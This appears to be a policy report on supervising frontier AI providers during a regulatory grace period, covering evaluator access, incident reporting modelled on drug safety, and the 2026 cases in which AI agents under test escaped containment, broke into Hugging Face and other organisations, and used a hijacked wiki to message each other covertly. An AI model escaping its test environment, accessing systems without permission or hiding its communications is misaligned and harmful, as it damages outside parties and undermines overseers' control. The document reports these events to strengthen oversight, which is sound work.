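Before August 2026, the AI Office could have sought much of this access by agreement. AISI, a research body inside a British ministry, tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off before the model's release, and did not need the EU's powers. A supervisor in a grace period could work down a list like this one, starting with the requests that are easiest for a provider to meet.

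| Request | What it helps to check | Main risk or cost for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Full records of one test, which the supervisor picks | Grading, cheating, broken tasks | Staff time |
| A rerun by an outside tester | Repeatability | Computing time |
| A version without safeguards | The capability behind the refusals | Misuse if access leaks |
| Reasoning text and internal readings, viewed at the provider's office | Test awareness, sandbagging | Trade secrets |
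| A copy of the weights | Almost everything | Theft of the model |

The agreement should state who may publish what, since a tester that needs the provider's permission to publish can't be fully independent. A supervisor could give the provider two weeks to identify trade secrets and correct factual errors, but not the right to block publication. If a provider refuses a request, the supervisor should record the reason and ask again when its powers begin.

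### Objections from confidentiality and security

The strongest objection to deep access is the risk of theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it indefinitely, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. A small public office may also protect its computers less well than a large AI company does. These are good reasons not to take a copy, but most checks don't require one. Evaluators can work at the provider's premises, on its machines, and take away only their results.

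Switching off logs also makes it harder for security staff to notice intruders. The evaluators may cause harm too, as AISI's agents did when they acted without permission on the live internet. The supervisor should therefore keep its own complete record while the provider's logs are off. The provider could still log who connects and how much data leaves the building, which would help it spot a theft without revealing the test questions.

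Supervisors should take similar care with trade secrets. Experts whom the Commission appoints must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures throughout. But under the regulation, a company that voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings against another provider agrees that the other provider's outside lawyers and technical experts may see them. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, and the lawyers and experts may not share the documents with their client. Before a company volunteers test records during a grace period, the supervisor should tell it in writing whether those records could be included in the file for such proceedings.

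Some test details should stay out of public reports, because a published biology test may help an attacker and a provider can train its next model on published questions. Reports can still include the number of trials, who ran them, the margin of error and the result that would have counted as dangerous. A provider that withholds this information on security grounds should have to explain to the supervisor how an attacker would use it.

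## Getting incidents reported and reading the reports, with lessons from drug safety

No test before release can cover everything that millions of people will do with a model. Drug regulators face the same limit, because a trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a dangerous reaction that affects one in 10,000. They therefore keep monitoring drugs after approving them, and they have decades of experience collecting reports of harm and dealing with the ways those reports can mislead.

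### How drug regulators watch medicines after approval

A doctor whose patient's liver fails soon after a new prescription can report the case on suspicion alone, without proving that the drug was responsible. A report generally counts as valid if it identifies a patient, a reporter, a drug and a suspected reaction, so a doctor can file one in a few minutes. A single report proves little, because livers fail for many reasons. But ten similar reports from unconnected hospitals may amount to a **signal**, a pattern that suggests a new hazard and calls for investigation.

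Drug companies have stricter duties than doctors. In the EU they must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days and other suspected reactions within 90. New drugs get extra monitoring, usually for five years, and their leaflets carry a black triangle to encourage patients and doctors to report any suspected reactions. Companies also write periodic reviews, by default every six months for a drug's first two years on the market and less often after that. Each review includes an estimate of how many people have taken the drug.

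If a signal looks real, the regulator can ask for a follow-up study. In one English scheme, researchers identified every patient who had received a selected new drug and sent the prescribing doctors a questionnaire. Such a study also counts the patients who had no problem, so researchers can calculate a rate of harm, which they can't do from reports alone.

Most of these methods have a workable equivalent for AI:

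| Drug safety | What an AI supervisor could do |
|---|---|
| Accept reports on suspicion | Ask only who is reporting, which version of which model, what happened and when |
| Shorter deadlines for serious reactions | Set deadlines by severity, as the Code of Practice does |
| Extra monitoring of new drugs | Call the provider every week for the first month after a release |
| Periodic reviews with patient numbers | Ask for incident totals and usage figures in each six-monthly model report |
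| Follow-up studies | Ask the provider to search a fixed sample of its logs for one problem |

### What doctors leave out and what companies send late

Most suspected drug reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and checked how many had been reported. The median share unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

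That range is too wide for a regulator to estimate the number of cases from the number of reports. Sixty reports would mean about 1,000 cases at the median rate of underreporting, but about 330 if 82 percent of cases go unreported and 3,000 if 98 percent do.

Serious reactions were only somewhat more likely to be reported. In the 19 studies that followed a particular severe reaction to a particular drug, the median share that went unreported was still 85 percent. In five hospital studies of more serious reactions, it was 95 percent.

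*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. An AI supervisor can help improve both by publishing examples of the incidents it wants reported and by telling people who report incidents what it did with the information.

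Companies have lawyers and reporting departments, and they fail in different ways. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study of more than 4.4 million reports that medical device makers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration between September 2019 and December 2022. The makers had 30 days to report each event.

| When the report arrived | Reports | Share |
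|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The headline figure of "over 1.2 million" overdue reports includes those without a usable date, some of which may have arrived on time. The number known to be late is 600,497, or 16 percent of the reports with valid dates. These include reports of 1,004 deaths. Reports on high-risk devices were late more often (22.4 percent) than reports on low-risk ones (6.9 percent), which makes it harder to catch serious problems early.

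Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The study could not establish why the reports were late, but calling those three companies might have done more good than sending a reminder to all 3,028 manufacturers. The study recommended more active enforcement, according to MedTech Dive. A supervisor can't enforce the rules during a grace period, but it can measure lateness if its form asks for the dates when the incident happened, when anyone at the company first noticed it, and when the company sent the report. The form should reject a blank or impossible date but accept "unknown" with a reason, so that nobody delays an urgent report because a detail is missing.

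### What AI companies have to report

Under the AI Act, a provider whose model carries systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets a deadline in days, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code must still report incidents but has no fixed deadline.

Article 73 of the Act sets separate reporting rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance would simplify these rules for sectors that already have equivalent ones. A power company, for example, would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under its sector's existing rules.

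In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with later laws in New York and Illinois, which also cover incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives companies less time to report incidents, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

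| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
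| AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent danger |
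| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The Code's deadlines start when the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the provider is doing about it. The analysis of root causes can come later, but the provider must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also look for incidents itself, in sources such as police reports, the press, social media and research papers, so that it doesn't leave incidents unreported just because nobody told it about them.

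The public cannot yet learn from these rules how often AI causes serious harm. As of early December 2026, there is no public count of the incident reports that the AI Office has received. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, bars the state from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's first report may therefore contain little more than a few numbers. Including the median delay between discovering an incident and reporting it would make the report more useful without identifying anyone.

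### Near misses and incidents inside the company

Suppose an AI agent obtains the passwords to a hospital's computers, and a technician notices before the agent uses them. The AI Act does not define an "incident" and requires only serious ones to be reported, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on Article 73. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus among researchers on a definition as of July 2025, but its own definition includes near misses.

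The stolen passwords would be only a near miss under the Code, so a signatory would not have to send an incident report about them. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that near misses can be a reason to update the model report, but the Code requires that update only within a reasonable time. The signatory would also have to mention related near misses when it reports a serious incident. The AI Office might therefore not hear about the stolen passwords until a second agent had shut the hospital down.

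California's list is narrower. With one exception, the triggers that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even if nobody is hurt, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

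Incidents during internal testing fall into a similar gap. Under SB 53, large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they must report an actual internal incident only if it meets one of the triggers above. When OpenAI's models escaped a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the law did not cover it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

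The Code goes further by covering serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Under that wording, a provider would apparently have to report a cyberattack by an unreleased model within five days. The provider could object that the Act does not apply to a model that is never placed on the EU market.

A supervisor can ask providers to report near misses before these points are settled, but it needs a definition that excludes routine events. For example, a model's refusal to write malware is not a near miss, and providers see enormous numbers of such refusals. One workable rule is to count an event as a near miss if only luck, or the last remaining safeguard, prevented a serious incident. The case of the technician who happened to notice the passwords would count because it was luck that he or she noticed them. The supervisor should state that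 the rule also applies to models that only employees can use.

### Hearing from staff, customers and the public

A company reports only the incidents it notices and chooses to pass on, so drug regulators also take reports from patients. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) studied Britain's Yellow Card Scheme and concluded that patients reported different kinds of drugs and reactions than professionals did, and that patients' reports could produce new signals of possible harm.

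The EU now has three comparable channels for AI, according to the European Commission. Anyone who believes a provider supervised by the AI Office has broken the Act can use a complaint tool, people who work with providers can use a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel. The AI Office treats what it receives as confidential.

In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for a whistleblower channel with anonymous communication and set response times, because they considered the existing legal protections too limited. The whistleblower tool opened in November 2025, but the EU's legal protection against retaliation did not cover breaches of the AI Act until August 2026. For most of the grace period, an engineer who sent the AI Office a secure message would have had a weak case if her employer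 dismissed her for it. The Code lists non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but this helps employees only if their employer takes the Code seriously.

All three channels are for alleged infringements. A customer whose AI agent nearly deleted the payroll may not know whether anyone has broken a law, and may not bother to report it. California's portal is closer to the drug-safety model in that members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the near-deletion of a payroll would not meet the portal's high threshold for harm.

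SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Its specific protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the payments team who discovers something alarming would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

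A supervisor can easily open these channels to more reports by adding the option "I don't know whether this breaks a rule" to the form. It should also send every reporter a reference number and, a few weeks later, a short account of what happened next.

### Rehearsing the form

The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. By then the duty to report had applied for three months. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template has no field for whether a report is the first one, an update or the final one, although the Code requires all three. An official with several reports about one incident would have to work out their order from the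 dates.

A trial run would probably have exposed this within a day. EU financial supervisors held one in 2024, before the Digital Operational Resilience Act required banks, insurers and other firms to submit registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. About 1,000 firms volunteered to send in drafts. Only 6.5 percent of the registers the supervisors analysed passed all 116 data checks, but half of the rest failed fewer than five, which suggests that many firms had misunderstood only a few fields. The supervisors told firms about their errors, and the firms could correct them before the real deadline in 2025.

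The checks tested whether firms had completed the registers properly, but could not show whether a bank had left out an embarrassing supplier. An AI supervisor has far fewer firms to deal with and can test their judgement about what to report, as well as whether they filled in the forms correctly.

It could send every provider the same invented incident and ask for a completed form. For example, late on a Friday, a hospital emails a provider's support desk to say that an AI agent has deleted its appointment records. Support staff read the email on Monday and suspect the model. On Wednesday an engineer confirms that the model did it. On Thursday the hospital restores the records from a backup, but it has already postponed 40 operations. Four providers might respond like this:

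| Provider | Knew of the model's involvement | Category | Form sent | Problem with the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday | Critical infrastructure | Wednesday | None |
| B | Wednesday | Serious harm to health | Twelve days later | No model version |
| C | Wednesday | Near miss | Not sent | |
| D | Monday | Critical infrastructure | Thursday | No model version |

Providers A and B disagree about when the reporting period began, and the Code's reference to reasonable suspicion supports A's answer. They also disagree about the incident's category. Because the hospital had a backup, the disruption may not count as irreversible, in which case the two-day deadline would not apply. Provider C's answer is the most worrying, because the supervisor would have heard nothing about 40 postponed operations. Provider D decided that the two-day deadline applied but reported a day late. Two of the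 three forms lack a model version, so the supervisor should make that field more prominent before blaming anyone.

The exercise needs no legal powers and reveals no secrets, since the incident is fictional. The supervisor should run it in the first two months, publish its preferred answers, and repeat it later with a new case. It should also send one case at an inconvenient time, such as during a holiday period, because real incidents can happen when compliance staff are away.

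### Reporting first and product rules later

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software with digital elements, applies its reporting duties first. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect their products' security, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act's other duties, such as designing products securely, begin 15 months later, on 11 December 2027.

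A manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. One submission reaches both ENISA and the national response team. The European Commission explains that in exceptional cases the national team may delay passing the information to its counterparts in other countries, for instance because a leak would help attackers.

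Because reporting starts first, the authorities will have more than a year of data on which products attackers exploit before they have to judge whether those products are secure enough. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, whereas the AI Act gave providers of older general-purpose models until August 2027 to comply. However, the rules on inspections and fines don't start until December 2027, so manufacturers have a grace period too. If many of them report promptly before then, it will be encouraging evidence that companies comply with duties regulators can't yet enforce, although manufacturers also have commercial reasons to get exploited flaws fixed quickly.

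The launch left little time for practice. ComplexDiscovery noted beforehand that the platform was due to go live on the day the duty began. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed that it was running by 14 September. A supervisor that follows the same order would benefit from opening its platform a few months early and practising on it with invented cases.

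### Does one model stand out?

Someone has to look for patterns in the reports. Drug regulators often start with the **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR), which compares the share of one product's reports that involve a given kind of problem with the same share for all other products.

In an invented example, a supervisor has 200 reports about model A, of which 12 describe the model gaining unauthorised access to a computer system. It has 1,000 reports about other models, of which 15 describe the same thing. The ratio is

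PRR = (12 ÷ 200) ÷ (15 ÷ 1,000) = 6% ÷ 1.5% = 4.0.

Unauthorised access is four times as prominent in the reports about model A. To see whether chance could explain this, the supervisor calculates how many such reports each group would have if the problem were equally prominent in both. Unauthorised access accounts for 27 of the 1,200 reports, or 2.25 percent, so the supervisor would expect 4.5 among model A's 200.

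| | Unauthorised access | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 (expected 4.5) | 188 (expected 195.5) | 200 |
| Other models | 15 (expected 22.5) | 985 (expected 977.5) | 1,000 |

For each of the four counts, the supervisor squares the difference from the expected number and divides by the expected number. The sum is the chi-squared statistic:

12.5 + 0.29 + 2.5 + 0.06 ≈ 15.3.

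Under a common rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed for drugs in 2001, a combination is a possible signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2 and chi-squared is at least 4. Model A passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 13.4 even after the usual correction for small numbers.

The next step is to read the 12 reports. If eight of them came from different customers describing the same event, model A has five cases among 193 separate reports, and the PRR falls to about 1.7. Checking many combinations also produces some false alarms by chance. With ten models and twenty kinds of problem, a supervisor might find four or five combinations that have more reports than expected and a chi-squared value above 4, even if no model has a real problem.

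The PRR calculation doesn't account for how much each model is used, so a PRR of 4.0 doesn't show that model A gains unauthorised access four times as often as other models. Suppose customers gave model A 600 million tasks and the other models 150 million. If model A had 2 reported cases per 100 million tasks and the others had 10, model A would have the lower rate despite its high PRR.

The ratio also depends on what else people report. If another 200 customers complained that model A was rude, the PRR would fall to 2.0 and chi-squared to about 3.4, just below the threshold. The signal would disappear even though the model had gained access to as many systems as before. A supervisor should therefore use the PRR to decide which reports to read first, and use a follow-up study to estimate how often unauthorised access happens. For example, it could ask the providers of model A and one other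 model to each search 100,000 randomly chosen agent tasks for unauthorised access and report how many cases they find.

### How many incidents did nobody report?

If a supervisor has two separate sources of incident reports, it can also use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents it is missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch carry a mark.

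Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year and outsiders, such as customers and researchers, report 25. Ten incidents appear in both lists. The companies therefore reported 10 of the 25 incidents that outsiders found, or 40 percent. If they reported 40 percent of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of

40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100.

The supervisor has seen 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents, so an estimated 45 have gone unseen.

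The answer depends heavily on the number of matches:

| Incidents in both lists | Estimated total | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 8 | 125 | 57 | 68 |
| 10 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 20 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

If staff miss two of the ten matches because the descriptions differ, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. Even with perfect matching, the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 60 to 130. The supervisor can therefore say it is probably missing dozens of incidents, but the estimate is too imprecise to support an exact figure such as 45.

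The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident in one is no more or less likely to appear in the other. This is rarely true, because a dramatic failure attracts journalists and also forces the company to report, while a quiet one escapes both. Suppose there are 120 incidents, of which 20 are dramatic and have an 80 percent chance of appearing in each list, and 100 are quiet and have a 10 percent chance. On average, each list will contain 26 incidents, with about 14 in both, and the formula will give a total of about 49. The supervisor would think it had seen most of the incidents when it had missed more than two thirds of them.

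Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If companies report mainly what outsiders can't see, the overlap will be small. Suppose 15 of the 40 company reports concern internal tests that no outsider could have known about. The supervisor should set these aside and use the remaining 25, which gives 25 × 25 ÷ 10, or about 63 incidents visible to outsiders. The method can't estimate how many internal incidents the companies kept to themselves, because there is no second list to compare with theirs. Supervisors have to look for those through log searches, whistleblowers and eventually inspections.

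The supervisor can make the lists more independent by recording who reported first and whether one report prompted the other. If a company reports an incident the day after a newspaper describes it, that match is weak evidence of what the company would have reported unprompted.

### Where AI differs from drugs

Drug monitoring can work even though doctors don't report most cases, because so many people take medicines. If a drug causes 500 cases of liver failure and doctors report 6 percent of them, the regulator still gets 30 reports. At the same rate, an AI failure that happens 50 times would produce three reports, the minimum for a signal. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, so one provider with a poor reporting system could leave a large share of incidents unreported.

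A drug also contains the same substance in 2026 as it did in 2016, so regulators can combine ten years of reports. An AI provider may change a model, its safeguards or its tools several times in a few months, sometimes without changing the model's name. Reports from March may describe a flaw that the provider removed in April, or reports of a new flaw in the April version may be hard to spot among older, unrelated ones. The supervisor needs every report to give the exact version and the tools the model could use. It also needs a log of changes from each provider to see whether a cluster of reports began after a change.

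The comparison group also changes. If every provider releases a new agent in the same season, unauthorised access may become more common across all of them. Each model's PRR would stay near 1, and the method would miss the increase in danger. Supervisors should therefore track the number of serious reports as well as the ratios.

Drug regulators can also estimate from sales and prescriptions how many patients have taken a drug. No public source gives the equivalent for AI, and it isn't obvious what to count, because an agent with a company's passwords has far more opportunity to break into a system than a chatbot answering a question about cooking. Providers have much of the relevant information in their logs. During a grace period, a supervisor could ask each provider for a monthly count of agent tasks in which the model could run code or log in to other systems. Even counts rounded to the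 nearest ten million would let the supervisor calculate rough incident rates.

Nobody has the figure for open models, because people run them on their own computers. Reports about these models will come mostly from victims and from the security firms that clean up after incidents, so a supervisor should get to know those firms before it needs them.

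## Ending or extending a grace period, and what the EU's first one shows

The evidence a supervisor collects during a grace period should help it decide when to start enforcing. The EU's AI Office did not have to make that decision, because the AI Act had set 2 August 2026 as the end of its grace period. In the last two weeks of that period, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had broken into the computers of outside organisations. The AI Office could not yet compel either company to explain how this had happened.

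### What outsiders can tell about the AI Office's year

The AI Office has published very little about its findings, so the best evidence of them is what it did next. It sent its first formal questions in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said some providers did not receive any because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal requests.

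The AI Office therefore ended the year knowing which companies it still had to question, which is useful to an office with few staff. The list of those companies also shows how easily they could ignore the office. For a year, they had been required to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published only a cursory one or none.

The AI Office seems to have been less successful in getting access to new models. By 11 May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Commission had met the company four or five times without discussing access to its models, according to Reuters. OpenAI had offered access unprompted. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August, IAPP reported. Britain's AISI tested the model without any such powers. The Commission's meetings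 with Anthropic may have covered test results and safeguards, but a supervisor that waits to ask for access until it can demand it loses months in which a provider might have agreed.

| Subject | What is publicly known | What the public record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | More than 30 companies needed formal questions about copyright | How many dialogues the AI Office held, and where providers fell short |
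| Capabilities | The AI Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to advisory bodies in November 2026 | Which dangerous capabilities providers reported during the year, and how early |
| Evaluations | In August it asked how much access providers give to outside evaluators | Whether it found any provider's evaluation inadequate |
| Incidents | OpenAI notified the EU of one breach under the Act and later filed a report on another incident | The number of reports, and when they arrived |

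Confidentiality is a good reason not to name companies, but it doesn't explain why the AI Office published no totals. The office could have reported how many model reports it read and how many described tests too weak to support the reports' conclusions.

### The breaches that came to light in July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, namely GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out of that environment and took the test answers from Hugging Face.

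The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest dating from April, in which Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

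OpenAI had received warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

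In September outside researchers revealed another case, in which OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report from the company, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The article dates the takeover to May.

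### Two rounds of formal questions

News accounts date the AI Office's requests for information to both August and October, because there were at least two rounds.

| Round | Sent | Recipients | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 24 August 2026 | Selected providers, including some of the most advanced | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release, copyright |
| On the incidents | October 2026, with further questions reported in November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Every case in which a model broke containment, any effects in the EU, and what the company has changed since |

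The first letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. According to Euractiv, companies are legally obliged to answer, but the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering.

Virkkunen described the general round again in two October speeches, so it is easy to confuse with the second. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) shows that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic because of the attacks. The AI Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting that day and has since contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk records that by late November the Commission was also asking about reports that new models are becoming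 harder to monitor.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient. This is the clearest public sign of what the AI Office could not get through voluntary requests. It doesn't prove that either company withheld anything, because both were still investigating in August and may not have had the answers.

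The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, or in January if the decision slips, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the record, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios, but the Commission has confirmed sending incident requests only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

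### Does the AI Act apply when a test escapes?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The agents were being tested when they broke into other organisations' systems, so the companies may not have breached the Act.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty. The duties for models with systemic risk apply to models that have been placed on the market, but the model in this case was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters considers this a structural gap, because the most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities take place before release.

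However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out, and nobody knows how that limit applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI could argue that it planned no such test, while the Commission could argue that the model affected real computers at Hugging Face, regardless of what OpenAI had planned.

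Released models were also involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, so its provider had to secure it and report serious incidents, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses. But OpenAI's technical report named the research model as the main driver of the intrusion. Anthropic's duties may differ from one incident to the next, because its incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The Commission would have to establish which of these was on the market on the day of each incident.

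Another way around the problem, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, would be for the Commission to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then be judging how the company manages risk, using the breach as evidence. Whether a court would accept this probably depends on how closely the failed assessment was connected to a model on the market.

OpenAI's reporting doesn't settle the matter. It filed a report about the wiki but no formal one about another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A company can file a report as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

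Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to explain its reading of the exemption as soon as possible. Küsters proposes that the Commission do so through the Code of Practice or guidance, and points out that independent aviation accident investigators also cover test flights. Ideally, the Commission would have answered at the start of the grace period, when no company had a case to defend.

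American state laws have a similar weakness. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that the laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably would not have required OpenAI to report the breach, partly because it may not have met their catastrophic-risk test. Often nobody can judge whether a breach meets that test without the information a report would contain.

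### Can the Commission fine conduct from before August 2026?

Most of the known events in the possible cases happened before the Commission could fine anyone, although news reports mention fines of up to 3 percent of turnover. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights rules out a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and EU courts have applied that principle to competition fines. The Commission therefore probably can't fine a breach that was over by 2 August 2026, but no court has tested this reading of the Act.

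A breach that continued is different, and so is a new one about old events:

| Conduct | Can the Commission fine it? |
|---|---|
| A provider failed to contain a test that ended in July 2026 | Probably not |
| A provider was still relying on an inadequate risk assessment in September | Yes, for the time since 2 August |
| A provider knew in July of an incident it had to report, and reported it in September | Probably, for the delay since 2 August |
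| A provider gives a misleading answer in October about events in April | Yes |

The third row may matter for the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI's leadership knew about the takeover weeks before the company spoke about it. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. If the research exemption doesn't apply, that date could decide whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

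Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum fine for a misleading answer as for breaching the main duties, 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, though Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for misleading answers. The Commission can also use what it learns about the spring and summer to demand better safeguards now, even where it can't impose a fine.

### Did leniency delay the discovery?

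The time between an incident and its disclosure is the time the company takes to notice what happened plus the time it then takes to tell someone.

| | Before the company noticed | Between noticing and telling the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest incidents | 12 to 16 weeks, from April to 24 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI's warning signs before the Hugging Face breach | Not clear | About 8 weeks from the first signs, or 24 days from the alarm on 27 June |
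| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | Not clear | Weeks |

The best argument that leniency did harm comes from OpenAI's warning signs. In late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, the company had what a supervisor would call a near miss. A company that expected inspectors might have stopped its tests or warned the AI Office. OpenAI faced no fine for keeping quiet, and the AI Office could not ask for its test records. The AI Office's later dissatisfaction with the voluntary documents also fits the view that leniency did harm.

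Anthropic's incidents are evidence against it. The company could not have reported them in April, May or June because it didn't know about them. Once it looked, it found them in a day and published them within a week, while it still faced no fine. A threat of fines might have made it look sooner, but Pfaff and Sanchirico's work on factories shows that it can also discourage a company from looking.

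Reporting was still incomplete after fines became available. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the wiki in September, and OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems. The missing report is only weak evidence of incomplete reporting, because the RubyGems incident may not have been serious enough to require one.

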